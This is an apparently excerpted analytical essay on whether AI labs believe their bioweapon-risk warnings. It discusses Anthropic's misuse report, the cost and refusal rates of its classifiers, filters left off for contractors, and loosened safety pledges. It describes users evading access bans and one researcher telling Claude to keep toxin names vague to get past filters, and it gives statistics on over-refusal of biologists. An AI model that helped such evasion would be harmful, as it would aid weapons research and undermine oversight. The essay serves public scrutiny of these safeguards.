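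Esvelt's record of warnings affects how much weight a new one should get. Dance writes in *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* that he is known in his field as "something of a Cassandra". The name doesn't imply that he is wrong, since Cassandra's prophecies were true. But a person who was alarmed about engineered viruses before chatbots existed would probably be alarmed about chatbots whether they added a little to the danger or a lot, so a change of mind by someone calmer would be stronger evidence.

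Drew Endy, the Stanford synthetic biologist, is one such person. He disagrees with the labs mainly about timing. He thinks current chatbots are not a major change, but models built for biology could be. Wain-Hobson quotes him on a different worry, that governments are accusing one another of having biological weapons programmes. The United States accuses North Korea and Russia and suspects Iran and China, while Russia and China accuse the United States. Endy says this wasn't happening ten years ago. Governments that suspect one another may start programmes of their own, with or without AI.

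Other specialists accept the danger but think the labs focus on the wrong version of it. Mauroni quotes an article by Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the Pentagon agency that deals with weapons of mass destruction, and Cassidy Nelson, who works at a British think tank. Hersman and Nelson complain that AI companies concentrate on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglect states, organised groups, explosives and chemical weapons. They want separate tests for viruses and nerve agents, because a chatbot's ability to help with one is a poor guide to its ability to help with the other. On this view, the labs could be overstating the danger of a lone terrorist with a virus while understating several others.

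Mauroni proposes better intelligence about people who might want such weapons and stronger security at laboratories. He asks how much the government should spend on a remote chance of attack when a natural pandemic could affect millions. That is a fair question about any expensive measure, but it is a weaker objection to DNA screening.

He also asks why Russia, China, North Korea or Iran would want an AI model to develop a new weapon when old ones such as anthrax would work. Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report suggests a partial answer, which is that scientists at state institutions want AI for the same reasons as other scientists, including help with grant applications.

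### Anthropic's five cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026) covered cyberattacks, fraud, propaganda and weapons software as well as biology. The biology section described five cases in which people in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude had used it for research that could support biological weapons. According to Anthropic, no private company had published such evidence from its own platform before.

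| Case | Research | Claude's part, according to Anthropic | Why Anthropic was concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Altering chikungunya, a virus that mosquitoes carry | Filters blocked a grant application; Claude later helped edit research papers | The applicants planned the work at a military institute |
| 2 | How bird flu adapts to mammals | Weaker models helped with planning, data analysis and writing | The virus could cause a pandemic if it spread easily between people |
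| 3 | How viruses in the smallpox family evade immunity | Drafted an entire grant application in about an hour | The findings could help to weaken a virus or to strengthen one |
| 4 | A catalogue of animal venoms, meant for new painkillers and other drugs | Helped to build the catalogue and design new molecules | Some of the molecules could cause paralysis |
| 5 | Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Helped with the design and the progress reports | The researcher told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague |

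Anthropic called these people working scientists and wrote, "We do not assert that they intended harm." It also said the cases were not evidence of an imminent biological threat aided by Claude. In the bird flu case, it estimated that Claude had given mainly clerical help, because Anthropic's filters had limited the researcher to its weakest models.

Most of the AI labs' warnings are about novices, but the people in these cases had institutions and colleagues, and some had access to high-containment laboratories. The report supports the claim that some state-backed scientists who do sensitive research want American AI badly enough to evade a ban on using it. It provides almost no evidence about whether a chatbot could make an untrained person dangerous.

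Outsiders could verify very little of this. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions, and much of the technical detail, saying that identifying the scientists might expose them to harm. That concern is reasonable, but without names the public can't look up the researchers' earlier papers or ask them what they were doing. Anthropic shared its findings on the first case with government authorities and other labs, who may know more than they have said. The National (2026) quoted a user of the social network X who complained that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified" and that the media repeats it.

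Volz reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that two outsiders reviewed the report before its release. They were Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defence, and Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Their approval is some evidence in the report's favour, but reading a company's report is a weaker check than examining the conversations behind it.

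### Did the scientists have something to hide?

Much of the case against these users depends on their secrecy. Wain-Hobson complains that none of the academics who commented on the report mentioned this secrecy.

But Anthropic doesn't allow anyone in these countries to use Claude, so any scientist there who uses it has to disguise his location, whatever he studies. Over 30 days, Anthropic looked for activity linked to the state institutions of hostile countries. It found about 35 separate research efforts, and according to the report most were "ordinary civilian science". If harmless researchers hide their location as often as dangerous ones do, hiding it is not evidence of a dangerous purpose.

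It is harder to explain why the researcher in the fifth case asked Claude to disguise the names of toxins, since nobody needs to do that to get an account. He may have wanted to protect an unpublished discovery, but the request is better evidence of a guilty secret than a false location is. The military setting also influenced Anthropic in the first case, but armies study infectious diseases to protect their soldiers, and the application itself suggested that civilians were doing the research.

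Anthropic also has a commercial interest in how people see these evasions. The same report accuses seven Chinese labs of using networks of fake accounts to copy Claude's abilities into their own models. Some of the biologists, too, had reached Claude through resellers that evade Anthropic's controls. If governments see such resellers as a route to biological weapons, they may help Anthropic shut down a trade that also costs it money. The company therefore has a reason to choose these cases and to stress the evasion, though that doesn't make the cases false.

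### A warning, ordinary research or private policing?

The outside reviewers were more certain about the users' intentions than Anthropic, which had shown them the report. Weber called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using the leading models. Anthropic had not said that, and Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company didn't know whether the chikungunya research "was meant to be weaponised". Monarez was a little more careful than Weber but also spoke of bad actors trying to improve their chances of building dangerous pathogens.

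Some of the press also went further than Anthropic had. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* described all five cases as Claude "being used to develop biological weapons". Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* called the activity in all 35 research efforts potentially concerning, without saying that most were ordinary science. Anthropic had said that laboratory evaluations show what a model can do but can't prove that anyone would use it to make a weapon. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* presented this as a comment on the five cases. Anthropic chose to publish cases that it knew would alarm people, but it didn't make these mistakes.

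Wain-Hobson reports that Gregory Koblentz, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told *Science* it was "not possible to determine what, if any, relationship" the research had to a state weapons programme. To judge that, Koblentz would want to know about the researcher's publications, the institution and its funding, and whether the country had an active programme. Anthropic may have had some of this information, but the public didn't.

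Virologists such as Kristian Andersen tended to see the work as ordinary science. Marc Eloit thought the scientists could have managed without AI, but he also said there was a very real risk of AI finding entirely new ways to make a virus more harmful, which is close to Endy's view.

The same facts also raised the question of who should decide what biologists may study. Andersen's fear that a company could shut down a line of research has some basis in the report. Anthropic admits it couldn't tell whether the work was legitimate. It had banned the accounts in the two toxin cases for breaking its location rules, which it could enforce without deciding whether the work was legitimate. For future models, it proposes giving the most powerful biological abilities only to users it has vetted, so it would be deciding which scientists to trust. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University,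 said in a story carried by the Florida radio station WDBO that companies like Anthropic and OpenAI now have to make "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight.

People who share this worry disagree about what to do. Andersen objects to a company restricting research at all. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, used the report to argue that the country shouldn't rely on companies acting voluntarily, according to Common Dreams. The physician Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, similarly pointed out that Anthropic had blocked the users without any law requiring it to. She headed one section "I am very, very worried". The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, has also concluded that the control of frontier AI depends too much on voluntary restraint, because competition may push companies to relax their policies.

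Philipp Hennig, a professor at the University of Tübingen, was irritated by what he called the "arrogant secrecy" of Amodei and others at the big AI companies, and said that any large commercial kitchen in Germany has stricter oversight. Anyone who thinks Anthropic raised the alarm to get new laws has to account for critics like Hennig, who distrust the company and want more regulation anyway.

### How independent are the outsiders?

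Many of the people who assess this danger share a funder, Open Philanthropy, which now calls itself Coefficient Giving. It has been a major supporter of the Forecasting Research Institute, and *Politico* reported in December 2023 that it had given RAND more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity. Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, an early backer of Anthropic. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, was also one of the trustees who help choose Anthropic's board, until he stepped down in December 2023 to avoid a conflict of interest.

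So when RAND, SecureBio and the Forecasting Research Institute all express concern, we should not treat their conclusions as independent. A foundation worried about AI will tend to fund people who already share its worry, and it doesn't need to tell them what to conclude. But funded researchers don't always find what their funder would expect. In January 2024, a month after the *Politico* article, RAND published the study in which chatbots made no clear difference to attack plans.

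Several outsiders also depend on the labs for information. The AI Security Institute can test unreleased models only because the companies let it. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who has advised the government on biological threats, was testing a chatbot for an AI company when its answers shocked him, according to The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026). The job gave him early access to the product but also made him a contractor to a company in the industry he was judging. He told the press what he had seen, which we would hardly expect from someone protecting a client. The labs responded to his and other scientists' accounts by playing down the danger, even though such accounts would suit a company that wanted to advertise its model's power.

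Biosecurity professionals benefit from attention to their field whether or not AI companies are involved. Leitenberg complained about this in 2005, and AI has since given them a new reason to ask for money. Weber wants to limit the most capable biological tools to trusted researchers, which is close to what Anthropic proposes. His agreement is less persuasive because Anthropic could choose its reviewers.

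The sceptics' interests deserve the same scrutiny. Academic biologists have a reason to say that the danger is small, because Anthropic's filters can interrupt their work. Virologists who study how viruses become more harmful have a second reason, because governments have been tightening the rules on such research. Eloit has less to lose than most because he has retired. Wain-Hobson, who read the five cases as a warning, also had a position to defend, since he has campaigned against this kind of research for years.

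Cremieux's post *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone* attacked the company's restrictions in June 2026. It argued that vivid imagined disasters are no substitute for data, and that regulation would delay access to the best abilities by less than a year because Chinese models would soon catch up. Mechanize, which sells training environments for AI and would benefit from faster development, sponsored the post. The argument about Chinese models still has to be judged on its merits, as do the labs' own claims. A year's delay might be worth a lot, but only if defenders used it to put DNA screening in place.

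Some statements are more persuasive because they go against the speaker's likely interests. Endy signed the letter asking Congress to regulate the sale of synthetic DNA, even though his field depends on buying it cheaply. Koblentz works in biodefence, which attracts more money when people are afraid, but he said that Anthropic's cases couldn't be tied to a weapons programme.

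## Do the labs behave as if they believe their warnings?

Companies can also act against their own interests. A lab's sacrifices may be better evidence of its beliefs than its statements are, provided that a cynical lab wouldn't have made the same sacrifices. Anthropic's conduct is the best documented because it publishes the most about itself, including things it might have preferred to hide.

### What the safeguards cost

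Anthropic runs classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block it if it seems to concern a biological or chemical weapon. In a January 2025 paper, the company reported that one version made its model 23.7 per cent more expensive to run and led it to refuse an extra 0.38 per cent of users' ordinary conversations. A year later, it described a design that added about 1 per cent to computing costs and refused about 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that for some models the classifiers accounted for close to 5 per cent of the total cost of answering users.

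These are the company's own figures, but they imply substantial spending. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. If Anthropic spent half of that on answering users (an invented share, for illustration), 5 per cent of that spending would be about $400 million in six months.

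The refusal rate of 0.05 per cent is an average over all users, most of whom never ask about biology, so the rate for biologists could be much higher. If one conversation in 100 concerned biology and all the mistaken refusals fell there, the filter would wrongly block 5 per cent of biology conversations. At the older rate of 0.38 per cent, it would block 38 per cent. Anthropic's averages don't show how often a working virologist is wrongly refused, and nobody seems to have published a rate for biologists alone.

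Complaints about how the labs handle biology are easier to find than measurements of it. Cremieux called Anthropic's approach "a confused mixture of ungrounded rhetoric, poor execution, and fear-mongering", and added that the company makes strong claims about biological risk but shows little public evidence of competence in biology. Poor execution wouldn't show that Anthropic is insincere, since a company that believes its own warnings may well build a clumsy filter.

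The filters also hinder a business Anthropic badly wants. NDTV's *Anthropic Sets Up Biology Lab To Ramp Up Its AI Drug Plans* reports that the company has bought a biotechnology start-up for a reported $400 million in stock, put the head of the drug company Novartis on its board and built a laboratory for physical experiments. In CBS News's *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease*, Morningstar analyst Malik Ahmed Khan said a drug company might pay hundreds of millions of dollars or more to make one medicine 2 per cent better. He also thought Anthropic hadn't yet worked out how to profit from this. The richest customers may hardly notice the filters, because Anthropic runs "trusted access programs" for approved users. The filters probably hinder students and small laboratories more, but those users wouldn't have paid much anyway.

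OpenAI added similar monitoring to ChatGPT agent in July 2025. The next month, Google DeepMind strengthened the protections on a version of Gemini that had reached its early-warning level for such weapons. When all the main competitors filter biology, each loses fewer customers by doing so. Anthropic also told investors that it believes "the market will reward" safe systems (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*). If the company is right, even a cynical lab would adopt some safeguards. The filters are therefore moderate evidence that the labs believe what they say about biology. They would be stronger evidence if we knew that they cost a lab more money than they brought in.

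The same article reports that about 6 per cent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety. That share covers every danger the company worries about, and some safety work needs people more than computers, so it is weak evidence about biology either way.

### Eleven months with the filters off

From May 2025, when Anthropic announced its stricter protections, until April 2026, its bioweapon filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had this access and produced some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which draws on Anthropic's August risk report. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic conceded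 that many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers it worries about.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had a Claude model search everything the contractors had typed. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to provoke bad answers, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62, plus 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

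Anthropic had accidentally tested how many people would misuse an unfiltered model. If nobody among 50,000 did, and the search missed no one, we can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate among such people was below about 6 in 100,000. This is mildly reassuring about motives. But the contractors knew they were working for an AI company, and at that upper limit a service with 100 million users would still have 6,000 who would misuse it.

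The lapse counts against Anthropic, but it is better evidence of carelessness than of disbelief. People make the same kind of mistake even when they know they are handling something deadly. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet programme who later defected, said the anthrax escaped at Sverdlovsk because workers had removed a clogged filter and nobody replaced it.

Anthropic's response to the failure is more informative. It published the failure, corrected its February judgement of the risk from "very low" to "low", and said that there were probably other gaps it didn't know about. A lab that only wanted to impress people with a dangerous product would have had no need to tell them that it had left a safeguard off. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares at the time, which gave it a reason to stay quiet, but it may have expected investors to learn of the gap eventually, in which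 case disclosing it early would do less damage. The Next Web points out that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards, so we can't tell whether other labs have been more careful or have just disclosed less.

### Promises that moved

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its capability thresholds, Anthropic pledged in 2023 not to release certain models until it had safeguards able to constrain them. According to TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic*, the company argued that the pledge gave it a commercial reason to finish the safeguards on time, since it would lose customers if it couldn't release new models. But Anthropic judged its own compliance and could change the policy when it liked.

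On 24 February 2026, Anthropic released a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that dropped the commitment to pause, which concerned stronger future models. Anthropic replaced it with regular risk reports and safety goals that it called ambitious but non-binding. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* notes that the company raised $30 billion in the same month, at a valuation of $380 billion. Anthropic kept its filters on biology, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, welcomed that existing protections would still apply across its models.

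A pledge to pause requires no sacrifice until a pause is due. A lab that had never believed in the danger would almost certainly have dropped the pledge at that point. A lab that did believe in it might have kept the pledge, or might have decided that pausing alone was useless. If a sincere lab would drop it half the time, Anthropic's decision to do so halves the odds that it is sincere. That loss of credibility is smaller than the gain from keeping the pledge would have been, because a cynical lab would hardly ever have kept it.

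Anthropic also changed its threshold for novel biological weapons, which used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker. By August 2026, it covered AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic said that its models might give significant uplift to relevant attackers but did not meet the new definition. There may be a good technical reason for the change, because "help" is vague and almost any textbook provides some. But Anthropic changed the threshold when its models had come close to it, which is when outsiders should be most suspicious. The company also loosened the biology safeguards on one of its public models during the year. Scientists who complain of false refusals had asked for this, and it also suited Anthropic's business plan.

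OpenAI had already added a similar exception to its safety framework in April 2025, saying that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, its first language models of that kind since 2019. Only weeks earlier, it had treated ChatGPT agent as possibly able to help a novice cause severe biological harm. Because strangers can cheaply remove an open model's safeguards, OpenAI's researchers had tested the larger model by training it to be as useful as possible for biological misuse. They reported that it still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" threshold, though they thought it might add slightly to what existing open models could do. If this test was sound, OpenAI behaved consistently with its warnings, since it released a model it considered fairly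 safe while keeping closed the ones it thought might be dangerous.

Meta had warned less than OpenAI or Anthropic, so it had less to contradict. Before releasing Llama 3 with open weights in 2024, it ran an exercise in which small teams planned chemical or biological attacks, and found no significant uplift from the model. The release is evidence of what Meta believed about Llama, but not of whether OpenAI or Anthropic believed their own warnings.

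Anthropic has kept releasing stronger models. In September 2026 it released a new version of Opus, ten days after Amodei published an essay asking the industry to slow down. In its draft share prospectus, the company described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier.

### "Somebody worse would do it"

The labs answer that if one careful company stopped alone, less careful rivals would take its customers and build the dangerous models anyway. Anthropic used this argument when it dropped its pledge, and devoted part of its February risk report to the benefits of operating as a frontier company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the company's share-offering documents that it will accept outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

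Altman made this argument before OpenAI existed. In May 2015, he wrote privately to Elon Musk that nobody could stop people from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email, which came out years later in a lawsuit, shows that he didn't invent the argument to excuse a product. But the founders of Anthropic later left OpenAI partly over safety, and Musk started a lab of his own, so each new careful company has become another rival that the others say they can't let win.

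Part of the argument is plainly true, because rivals do catch up. OpenAI previewed its o1 model in September 2024, and by January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had roughly matched it with a model that anyone could download. Steven Adler, who led the testing of dangerous abilities at OpenAI, cited this example when he warned of a "DeepSeek for bioweapons", according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Are We Ready for a ‘DeepSeek for Bioweapons’?* Some rivals have also been less careful. Musk's xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a published safety report, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the company.

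For biological weapons, though, the argument has a gap, because an attacker can try several chatbots and choose the least guarded one that is capable enough. Suppose Claude's filters stop 95 of every 100 dangerous requests and its rivals' filters stop 80. If Anthropic closed and its users moved to those rivals, four times as many of their dangerous requests would get through. How much this would help an attacker depends on whether Claude is more capable than the others. If it isn't, he can already use a rival, so Anthropic's filters barely inconvenience him and the world would be about as safe without them. If Claude is much more capable, its filters matter a great deal, but a pause would also delay the dangerous ability for everyone until the rivals caught up.

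So the argument is weakest when a lab is ahead. Anthropic seems to accept this. Semafor reported that under the February policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead, which leaves open a pause when it has one. To justify continuing when it is level with its competitors, Anthropic needs some other benefit, such as better laws, safety research that others copy, or AI that helps to build defences against disease. These benefits may be real, but they are much harder to measure than sales, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in how it counts them.

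The argument is almost no evidence of belief, since a sincere lab and a cynical one would both use it. A lab that meant it should at least be willing to accept binding rules that restrict everyone equally.

### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed its registration statement, or S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Investors can sue under American law if an S-1 misstates a fact or leaves out something important, so executives have to be more careful in it than in a speech.

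In the filing's letter to prospective shareholders, Anthropic's founders mention biological weapons only briefly. They say that people could misuse AI "to conduct cyberattacks or to design biological weapons", and that Anthropic has strict safeguards against this, according to the extracts in *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026). They also promise a great deal, including possible cures for cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

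The warnings to investors are blunter. Sputnik's *Anthropic Warns AI Could Potentially Be Used to Create Weapons* (2026) quotes Anthropic as writing that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that "could provide meaningful assistance to malicious actors" who want chemical, biological or other dangerous weapons. Sputnik is owned by the Russian state, which has its own reasons for quoting this passage. NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning* reports that Anthropic also warned that people might get round its safeguards or that the safeguards might "fail to operate as intended".

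"Have demonstrated" is stronger than what Anthropic said in May 2025, when it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had such abilities. But the sentence leaves out who the malicious actors are and how much the assistance would improve their chances. It would be true even if Claude had only saved a state laboratory a few weeks of work. *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* quotes an essay in which Amodei contrasts a "disturbed loner", who today probably can't release a plague, with a future in which "a genius in everyone's pocket could remove that barrier". His claim is about novices causing mass death, and the reported passages of the filing contain nothing so specific.

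The two statements are compatible, and nothing in the filing suggests that Anthropic privately thinks its biological warnings are nonsense. If it had told investors that biological misuse was a remote or theoretical concern, its critics would have had their best evidence so far.

But this part of a prospectus is weak evidence of a company's sincerity, because the company loses little by overstating risks there. Shareholders sue over dangers that were left out, and hardly ever because a listed danger failed to appear. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News, in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Anthropic went further than most. Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that its risk factors fill 93 of 335 pages, while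 SpaceX, which now owns xAI, used 38 of more than 250. The same article remarks that AI's enormous risk, together with its enormous potential, is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point. The share sale still set a record.

A few admissions in the filing are harder to explain as either caution or advertising. Anthropic warned that it may be unable to insure itself properly, because the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe caused by AI. It also wrote that defending against AI's harms is "to some degree in tension with the natural incentives of a for-profit company", which its critics have been saying for years.

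Mowshowitz, who fears AI more than Anthropic does, read the same document and thought the company was playing down the danger. In his view, it wanted to sound as much like a normal business as possible and understated how much it would pay for safety. He was mostly concerned with AI escaping human control. Still, the document was written to raise money and an alarmed reader found it too calm, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that Anthropic always exaggerates for money.

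### What executives say in private

In July 2026 Axios reported that it privately asks almost every AI leader which danger worries them most, and that almost all name a pathogen that spreads too quickly and silently to stop. Axios did not identify the leaders, and it called the scenario plausible but not likely.

If the labs were using biology merely as a convenient scare, we might expect their leaders to dismiss the risk in private. These leaders apparently didn't. However, an executive who talks to a reporter knows that the reporter may print what he says, even without his name, so the conversation is only partly private. The leaders were also asked for their *worst* fear, and someone can name a pandemic because it would be so terrible while thinking that today's chatbots add very little to the chance of one. The article is modest evidence that the leaders are sincere, but it doesn't show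 whether their warnings are accurate.

Axios cited a survey in support of the executives, in which 272 researchers put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 from AI-enabled weapons and similar means of mass harm at 12 per cent. The survey counted $100 billion of damage as a catastrophe even if nobody died, so a large enough cyberattack would qualify.

Internal arguments would be better evidence, and the August risk report shows part of one. Anthropic gave its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages and documents, had it check whether a draft of the report misrepresented what the company knew, and published the result. According to this review, senior staff had argued on both sides about whether to raise the company's estimate of the risk from misaligned AI, and one section erred on the side of too little alarm because it was "more reassuring than the full record supports". The dispute was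 about AI that acts against its developers' wishes, not biology, and a company's own model is a poor substitute for an outside auditor.

Samin, who thinks that Anthropic does far too little about the danger of AI smarter than people, has made the opposite charge. He wrote that its representatives talk about such risks in public but sound much like OpenAI's lobbyists when they meet officials. He invited readers to ask the officials themselves, but gave no examples. If he is right, the company expresses its alarm to the public, which includes the safety-minded people it wants to hire, and not to officials. In the S-1, Anthropic lists as a risk that employees who joined because of its safety commitments could become disillusioned. That gives it a reason to sound worried that has nothing to do with regulation. It also gives it a reason to be sincere, because a few thousand people who can read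 the company's internal messages would be hard to fool for long.

### A forecast that has come due

On 25 July 2023 Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that some steps in making a biological weapon required knowledge that people couldn't find on Google or in textbooks. He said AI could already supply some of this knowledge, though incompletely and unreliably. Based on "a straightforward extrapolation" to the systems expected in two to three years, he saw "a substantial risk" that AI would be able to "fill in all the missing pieces" if nobody put appropriate safeguards in place.

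The window ran from July 2025 to July 2026. He was forecasting what AI could do without safeguards, and the main closed models now have them, so the absence of an attack doesn't count against him. The fair test is whether unprotected models of that period could fill in all the missing pieces.

At the start of the window, models apparently couldn't supply the missing pieces for novices. The eight-week laboratory trial found no clear benefit from the models of mid-2025, and the people who planned attacks with Claude Opus 4 still made critical mistakes. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that models were probably approaching the point at which they could guide someone with a science degree but no biology training through the whole process. By his own account, then, models still couldn't supply those pieces two and a half years after he spoke.

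At the end of the window Amodei forecast, it is unclear whether he was right. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but nobody has published a laboratory trial of such a model with novices. Amodei was right about the direction and that labs would soon be unable to dismiss the risk. On the evidence so far, the rest of his forecast was probably too early.

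Amodei's wording makes it difficult to mark him down for this. Suppose "a substantial risk" meant a 30 per cent chance, and a sceptic would have said 5 per cent. If the models failed to fill in the pieces, the sceptic had given that outcome a 95 per cent chance and Amodei 70 per cent, so it favours the sceptic by only about 1.4 to 1. If they had succeeded, the result would have favoured Amodei by 6 to 1. A forecaster who warns of a "substantial risk" therefore stands to gain much more credit if the danger arrives than he would lose if it doesn't.

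### GPT-2 and Mythos

Frontier labs have twice held back a language model, citing dangers that did not involve biology. In both cases, outsiders could later check the lab's claims.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write several plausible paragraphs on almost any subject. It released only a small version, for fear that people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. Many researchers thought this was a publicity stunt. Over the next nine months OpenAI released larger versions one at a time, and two graduate students built and published their own copy of the full model. When OpenAI released the original that November, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Amodei was then OpenAI's research director, and Clark, who ran its policy work, defended withholding the full model.

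GPT-2 itself turned out to pose little danger. OpenAI had called the delay an experiment and admitted it might be the wrong decision, and the company published the reassuring result itself, so this looks more like a sincere error than a strategic alarm. Sceptics can still fairly say that some of the people now warning about biology have raised a false alarm before.

The release of Claude Mythos Preview went differently. In March, after a data leak, Fortune (2026) revealed that Anthropic was testing the model. On 7 April Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026), which describes "a striking leap" in test scores. The company said it would give the model only to selected organisations, which could use it to find and repair software flaws in their systems first. Some commentators called this marketing, as others had in 2019, and restricting a model as too powerful for the public does advertise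 it.

Britain's AI Security Institute then tested Mythos Preview. One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which no model had completed before. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts. The institute cautioned that the simulated network had no defenders, so the result didn't show that the model could break into a well-guarded one. But the central claim, that this model was much better at hacking than earlier ones, held up. Anthropic also gave up sales by restricting the model, at least for a while.

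The two cases are a very small sample, and they support different conclusions. The Mythos case gives some reason to think that Anthropic has measured something real when it reports a sharp rise in a dangerous ability. It gives much less reason to accept a claim about biology, because the institute could watch a program finish breaking into a network, whereas a chatbot's instructions are only one part of laboratory work. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, said of the company's drug research that in biology "the final test" is in "real lab work". Anthropic now has its own laboratory, where it could test its warnings the same way.
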